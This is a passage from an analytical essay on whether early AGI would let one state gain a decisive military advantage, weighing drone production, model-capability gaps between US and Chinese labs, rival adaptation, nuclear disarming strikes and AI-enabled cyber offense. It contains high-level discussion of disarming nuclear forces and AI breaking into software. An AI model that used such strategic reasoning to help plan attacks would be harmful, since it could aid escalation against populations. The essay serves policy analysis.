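An AGI that arrived in 2028 could start with far fewer robots, and fewer factories to make them, than one that arrived in 2032. On current trends, Denain and Rivière expect the world to be making about 500,000 four-legged robots a year at the end of 2027. Extending the trend to 2031 gives about 24 million a year, which they think is plausible if trials in surveillance, delivery and logistics succeed.

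When output grows by doubling, starting with less capacity causes a fixed delay. Suppose that factories in 2028 can make a quarter as many drones as factories in 2032. An AGI that arrived in 2028 would need two doublings to reach the output at which an AGI that arrived in 2032 would start. If output doubled every year, that would take two years, which is longer than the 18 months between retooling and the end of 2029 but less than half of the 54 months between retooling and the end of 2032. If output doubled every six months, the delay would be one year.

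Governments could remove some of that delay before AGI arrives. The US Army's SkyFoundry program aims to make and buy millions of drones within two or three years. If SkyFoundry or a Chinese equivalent reached that scale by January 2028, the country running it would already have working factories and a large stock of drones to update. Slow production would then be a much weaker reason to expect little change by the end of 2029.

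## Testing the claim that rivals will catch up, adapt or deter

Military power is relative, so a state gains no advantage by quickly adopting, integrating and producing new weapons if its rival does the same. Gradualists can therefore accept that the leader's forces would change fast and still deny that the leader would dominate. They expect rivals to get AGI soon after the leader does, to find ways of fighting that reduce its effect, or to deter an attack with nuclear weapons even if their other forces fall behind.

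### How far behind rivals are

The best public evidence on catching up compares closed models, which people can use but not copy, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight ones are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between the two countries.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out in November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

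The gap in cyber skills is wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

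If a gap of three to seven months persisted, a rival in the test case would get AGI between April and August 2028. That is early enough to matter at both judgment dates, but the real gap could be larger for several reasons.

Developers can train their models on material resembling public tests. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A company that kept AGI to itself for half a year would have a lead that no public comparison could show, although a Chinese company could have an unreleased model too.

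A rival also needs chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same AGI and used their chips equally well, the United States could run about seven copies for every Chinese one. China could still use its copies on the most urgent military problems, but it would struggle to match American research in every field.

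Spying could shorten the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Stealing a finished model would save a rival months of research, but it wouldn't ease the shortage of chips.

### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months may matter much more after AGI than today. Daniel Kokotajlo first argued this in 2019 and later corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). Kokotajlo starts from the claim that, since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead has probably been enough for such an advantage. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough.

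Kokotajlo still stands by that step. The mistake was to think that a leader could easily keep such a lead, which confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time a rival needs to match them. If two identical cars accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind supplies 90% of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Public research is like the wind. Kokotajlo concluded that it would be very hard for a project producing only a small share of all progress to stay years ahead, though one company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start might manage it.

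Suppose AGI makes research ten times faster, and the rival gets AGI six months after the leader. In those six months the leader does five years' worth of ordinary research. If all of it stays secret, the rival will need another six months to repeat it, and by then the leader will have done another five years' worth. If 90% of it reaches the rival, only six months' worth of ordinary research stays secret, and the rival could repeat that in about 18 days.

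Even five years of secrecy is far short of the 30 years in Kokotajlo's premise. To do 30 years of research during a six-month lead, the leader would have to work 60 times faster than normal. With a three-month lead, it would have to work 120 times faster. AI research might speed up that much, but weapons research seems less likely to, because it depends on physical trials.

The leader also has to turn its research into weapons. Suppose a new weapon takes 18 months to field and the leader starts on the day it gets AGI, 1 January 2028. The weapon enters service on 1 July 2029, when a rival six months behind has had AGI for a year. It would contain little of the leader's extra research, because it was designed before that research was done. If the leader instead spends its six-month lead on research and then starts the weapon, it enters service on 1 January 2030, just after the 24-month judgment.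 The rival has had AGI for 18 months by then.

| Time the leader needs to field something new | Rival three months behind | Rival six months behind | Rival twelve months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Lacks AGI for 2 more months | Lacks AGI for 5 more months | Lacks AGI for 11 more months |
| 6 months | Has had AGI for 3 months | Gets AGI at the same time | Lacks AGI for 6 more months |
| 18 months | Has had AGI for 15 months | Has had AGI for 12 months | Has had AGI for 6 months |
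| 36 months | Has had AGI for 33 months | Has had AGI for 30 months | Has had AGI for 24 months |

After a year with AGI, the rival may still have no counter in service. If it also needs 18 months to field the same weapon, it will field its first in January 2030, six months after the leader. The leader could exploit those six months only if it had built enough of the weapons and was willing to start a war. If the rival knew what was coming, it might instead spend its year on something quicker and cheaper than a copy, such as a decoy.

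The argument that rivals will catch up is therefore fairly strong for weapons that take a year or more to field, as long as the rival is no more than about six months behind. It is weak for software that the leader can use within weeks. It would also weaken if AI progress kept accelerating after AGI, because a rival six months behind might have only just reached human-level AI when the leader already had superintelligence.

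### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A leader might also turn a short lead into a lasting one through economic growth. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, considered whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do almost all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, so its growth rate may keep rising as its economy grows. In one of his examples, a country whose economy is 50% larger than another's is 14 years ahead at today's growth of 3% a year. If both follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year gap will amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy will be 128 times as large as the other's.

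Trade makes this harder because the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson replies that early leadership in AI might first raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce just over 70% of the world's output. The United States and its close allies together already produce about half.

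Davidson takes the objection about copying more seriously. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, and foreign engineers could take new machines apart to copy them. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

How fast rivals could copy the leading country's machines depends on their own AI. Human engineers might need months to understand a machine that an AGI had designed, and the leader could have replaced it by then. A rival with AI only a few months behind would copy it much faster. So a country that hopes to outgrow its rivals needs to start with a large enough lead in AI.

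The test case leaves little time for one country to outgrow a rival. If output doubles once a year, a six-month head start makes an economy only 1.4 times as large as an otherwise identical rival's. If it doubles every month, the same head start makes it 64 times as large. Outgrowing a rival is therefore unlikely to shift the balance by the end of 2032 unless factory output doubles much more often than once a year. Even a vast economic lead might not bring control over a nuclear-armed state. The American economy is already far larger than North Korea's, but the United States still can't dictate what North Korea does.

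### How a rival could adapt

A rival without AGI could still change how it fights. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) considers what would follow if AGI arrived, without forecasting when. Weisiger, a political scientist, expects AGI to make better and faster decisions than people, but thinks war limits the value of both quality and speed.

Better decisions help less against an unpredictable enemy. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses at random loses only a third of the rounds on average, however clever the opponent is. Weisiger also points to Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but they took an enormous risk, because French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best gamble available,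 but that gamble could still have failed. An AGI that minimized its losses in attacking a well-prepared defense might also still lose many soldiers or machines.

The point about gambles is weaker than it looks, because an AGI could change what each side knows. The German plan was risky largely because nobody could be sure how the Allies would respond. An AGI reading Allied messages would have reduced that risk. The comparison with games has a similar weakness. Nobody can outguess a random player at rock-paper-scissors, but a player who invented a fourth move that beat the other three would always win. A sensor that found hidden forces could be that kind of move. The point about prepared defenses is stronger, because dispersed troops, cover and heavy firepower would inflict heavy losses on an attacker even if its commander knew where everything was.

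Another of Weisiger's premises partly depends on AGI arriving late. Weisiger infers from the basic reasoning failures of present AI that a military AGI would have blind spots that enemies could find and exploit. But anyone who accepts that AGI will arrive can't assume it would make the mistakes of a 2025 chatbot. AGI could still have some blind spots, as skilled people do. An enemy would look hard for them, and the leader might not discover them before its first battle. They could give the leader some nasty surprises, but that isn't enough reason to expect its advantage to disappear.

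Weisiger also relies on air gaps, the practice of keeping important computers physically separate from outside networks, and says AGI would have no reliable way around them. Air gaps can fail, as they did when the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian nuclear equipment on an isolated network well before modern AI. But an attacker who wanted to disarm a country would have to get into many isolated systems and be confident that every attack would work when needed. Air gaps should therefore be better at preventing a complete victory than serious damage.

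An AGI's speed might bring larger gains than its cleverness. Weisiger accepts that an AGI could direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defenses, or watch a battlefield so closely that nothing could hide. But every innovation leads the other side to look for a countermeasure. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both armies invested in jamming equipment and simple nets. New systems would also suffer heavy losses in a war between great powers, so the leading state would have to keep replacing them.

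Ukraine may be a misleading guide to how quickly a rival could adapt. Both armies there can see what is destroying their vehicles, and neither has a large lead in research. In peacetime, a rival might not learn what AGI had designed until the first day of a war. Anti-drone nets are also quick to make, while countering an unfamiliar undersea sensor might take years.

Weisiger concedes that forces unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight an elite opponent conventionally, as the Iraq War showed. The disagreement with the fast-change view is therefore about whether AGI would create a gap that wide between great powers. Weisiger expects a smaller gap, because advanced armies could get many of the benefits of speed from weaker AI. That seems right for a rival that has adopted such AI, but much less so for one that has it only in its laboratories.

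Battlefield victory might also bring limited political gains. Weisiger points out that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military strength. This is a good argument against expecting AGI to bring world domination. It has less bearing on the balance of power, since a state could win control of a disputed sea without having to govern a hostile population.

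At the end of 2029, a rival would probably have only a few new weapons to adapt to, because most designs would still be in testing or production. By the end of 2032 there could be many more. The argument that rivals will adapt would then depend on whether the rival had its own AGI to help it develop countermeasures. A great power that still lacked AGI after five years would have little chance of adapting fast enough.

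### Defeating nuclear retaliation

As Fearon argued, a state can lose its conventional advantage and still deter an invasion if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give two conditions for superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage. Military capability must leap ahead very rapidly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. The leader must also undermine its rivals' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

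The second condition is hard to meet because a nuclear-armed defender can deter an attack without being able to win a war. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to risk the destruction of a major American city. A disarming attack would therefore have to be almost perfect.

Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95% of them, and missile defenses stop 95% of the rest. If each warhead's fate is independent, there is still about a 39% chance that at least one gets through. To cut that chance to 5%, the attack and the defenses would each have to be about 98.4% effective. In practice the warheads' fates wouldn't be independent, since one flaw in the plan could save many of them at once, and the attacker would have to estimate all these figures without a realistic rehearsal.

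Rendall and colleagues survey the ways fast-change writers think AI could overcome nuclear retaliation. One is to find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers. AGI could immediately start searching the sonar recordings and satellite images the leader already had, and might notice signs that analysts had missed. Launchers on land would probably be the easier target, though a rival could keep them in tunnels or surround them with decoys. To track every submarine continuously, the leader would need many more sensors at sea, a way to get their data ashore, and weapons near enough to strike all the submarines before any could fire.

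Building, placing and testing that equipment would probably take longer than 24 months, unless a navy already had most of it. Sixty months might be enough against a country with few submarines. But AGI could also help the defender hide its weapons. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might make nuclear forces more survivable in some respects.

Missile defense would take even more hardware. The leader would need large numbers of interceptors, radars and probably satellites. THAAD, a much more limited system, took 16 years to field. A rival could watch the construction and respond with more warheads, decoys, or weapons that avoid the defenses. Near-perfect national missile defense by the end of 2029 is therefore very unlikely. Building it by the end of 2032 would require both a major technical advance and the kind of industrial explosion Aschenbrenner describes.

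Attacks on command systems could come much sooner, because they may need almost no new hardware. If the leading state could stop a rival's launch orders from reaching its forces, it wouldn't have to find every missile. But nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for that situation, and Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. An attack that cut leaders off from their forces might cause the retaliation it was supposed to prevent. A government would need great confidence in its AGI to take that risk, and the AGI couldn't test the attack without alerting the rival.

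Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike, but is describing a world where hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them. That could change, though probably not by the end of 2029 with AGI at the level of a skilled remote worker. Even by the end of 2032, the leading state would need several uncertain projects to all succeed.

We should be less confident about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues say that guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear power is like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason not to rule this out, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence would succeed. A superintelligence would still need sensors to find a submarine.

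Katzke and Futerman argue that if states expected a rival's superintelligence to overcome their nuclear deterrents, they would have reason to attack data centers or chip factories before it was finished. These states might hope that a limited attack, perhaps only a cyberattack, wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would take a theoretical danger so seriously, or go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly underway.

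Such an attack could preserve the balance by slowing the leader down, but it could also start a war that upsets it. So gradualists can't count every strong response from a rival as a reason to expect slow change.

Nuclear deterrence also protects only part of a state's military position. Weisiger notes that great powers fight over matters beyond their core interests, where nuclear weapons don't guarantee peace. A state with a large conventional lead might win a naval war or force a rival out of a disputed region without threatening the rival's survival. Deterrence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a state will gain a decisive military advantage by either judgment date, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the balance will shift substantially.

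### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for gradualists because slow adoption and production would do little to delay them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, thinks AI's effects on cyber conflict may be among its largest and earliest, partly because AI developers can easily generate useful cyber training data.

Evidence from 2026 supports that expectation. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, an open-weight model broke into six versions of the Firefox browser on its own, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats, as Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported. In October so many critical software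 flaws became public that people called the month "Black October", according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

The same events show defenders at work, since people disclose flaws so that others can fix them. Lambert thinks more people and money are now going into repairs. The Firefox test also shows how quickly strong cyber abilities spread, because anyone could download the model. None of these events was an attack on a hardened military network, so they are better evidence that AI makes it cheap to break into ordinary software than that it could disable an army.

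Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to which side AI would help. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders can design and monitor their own networks. Lohn also lists the time that attacks take as an advantage for defenders, and bureaucracy as a disadvantage. AGI would probably erode that advantage quickly but might do little to reduce the bureaucracy. An attacker could therefore gain more than a defender in the first months, even if both had AGI.

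The defender might not have AGI yet. If a rival were seven months behind in cyber capabilities, it would reach the leader's starting level only in August 2028. Until then, the leader could attack networks defended by people and weaker AI, or break in quietly and wait. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. An advantage from early 2028 could therefore last after the rival had AGI.

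Weisiger replies that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to use whatever cyber capabilities it had. Past attackers did not have AGI, so their record is weak evidence about how many systems an AGI could break into. It is better evidence that defenders can often repair the damage and keep fighting. A cyberattack usually helps win a war only if the attacker takes advantage of the damage before it is repaired.

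This makes existing forces important. If the leader blinded a rival's air-defense network for three days, it would gain little unless it already had aircraft and missiles ready to strike. With those, it could do a great deal of damage without producing any new weapons, which could shift the balance in a regional war before the end of 2029.

Gradualists have to argue that isolated networks, quick repairs and fear of escalation would limit cyberattacks if they are to resist that conclusion. These are reasonable reasons to doubt that cyberattacks alone would bring a decisive advantage, but weaker reasons to expect the conventional balance to stay the same for the first 24 months, especially if the leader had a large lead and the rival's forces depended heavily on connected systems.

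The rival's cyber defenses would then improve with time. By the end of 2032, a rival that got AGI in mid-2028 would have had more than four years to search its networks and rewrite vulnerable software, though it might still depend on old equipment that is hard to update. A leader whose cyber advantage was largest in 2028 would have to use it early or lose some of it, which could make the first months after AGI the most dangerous.
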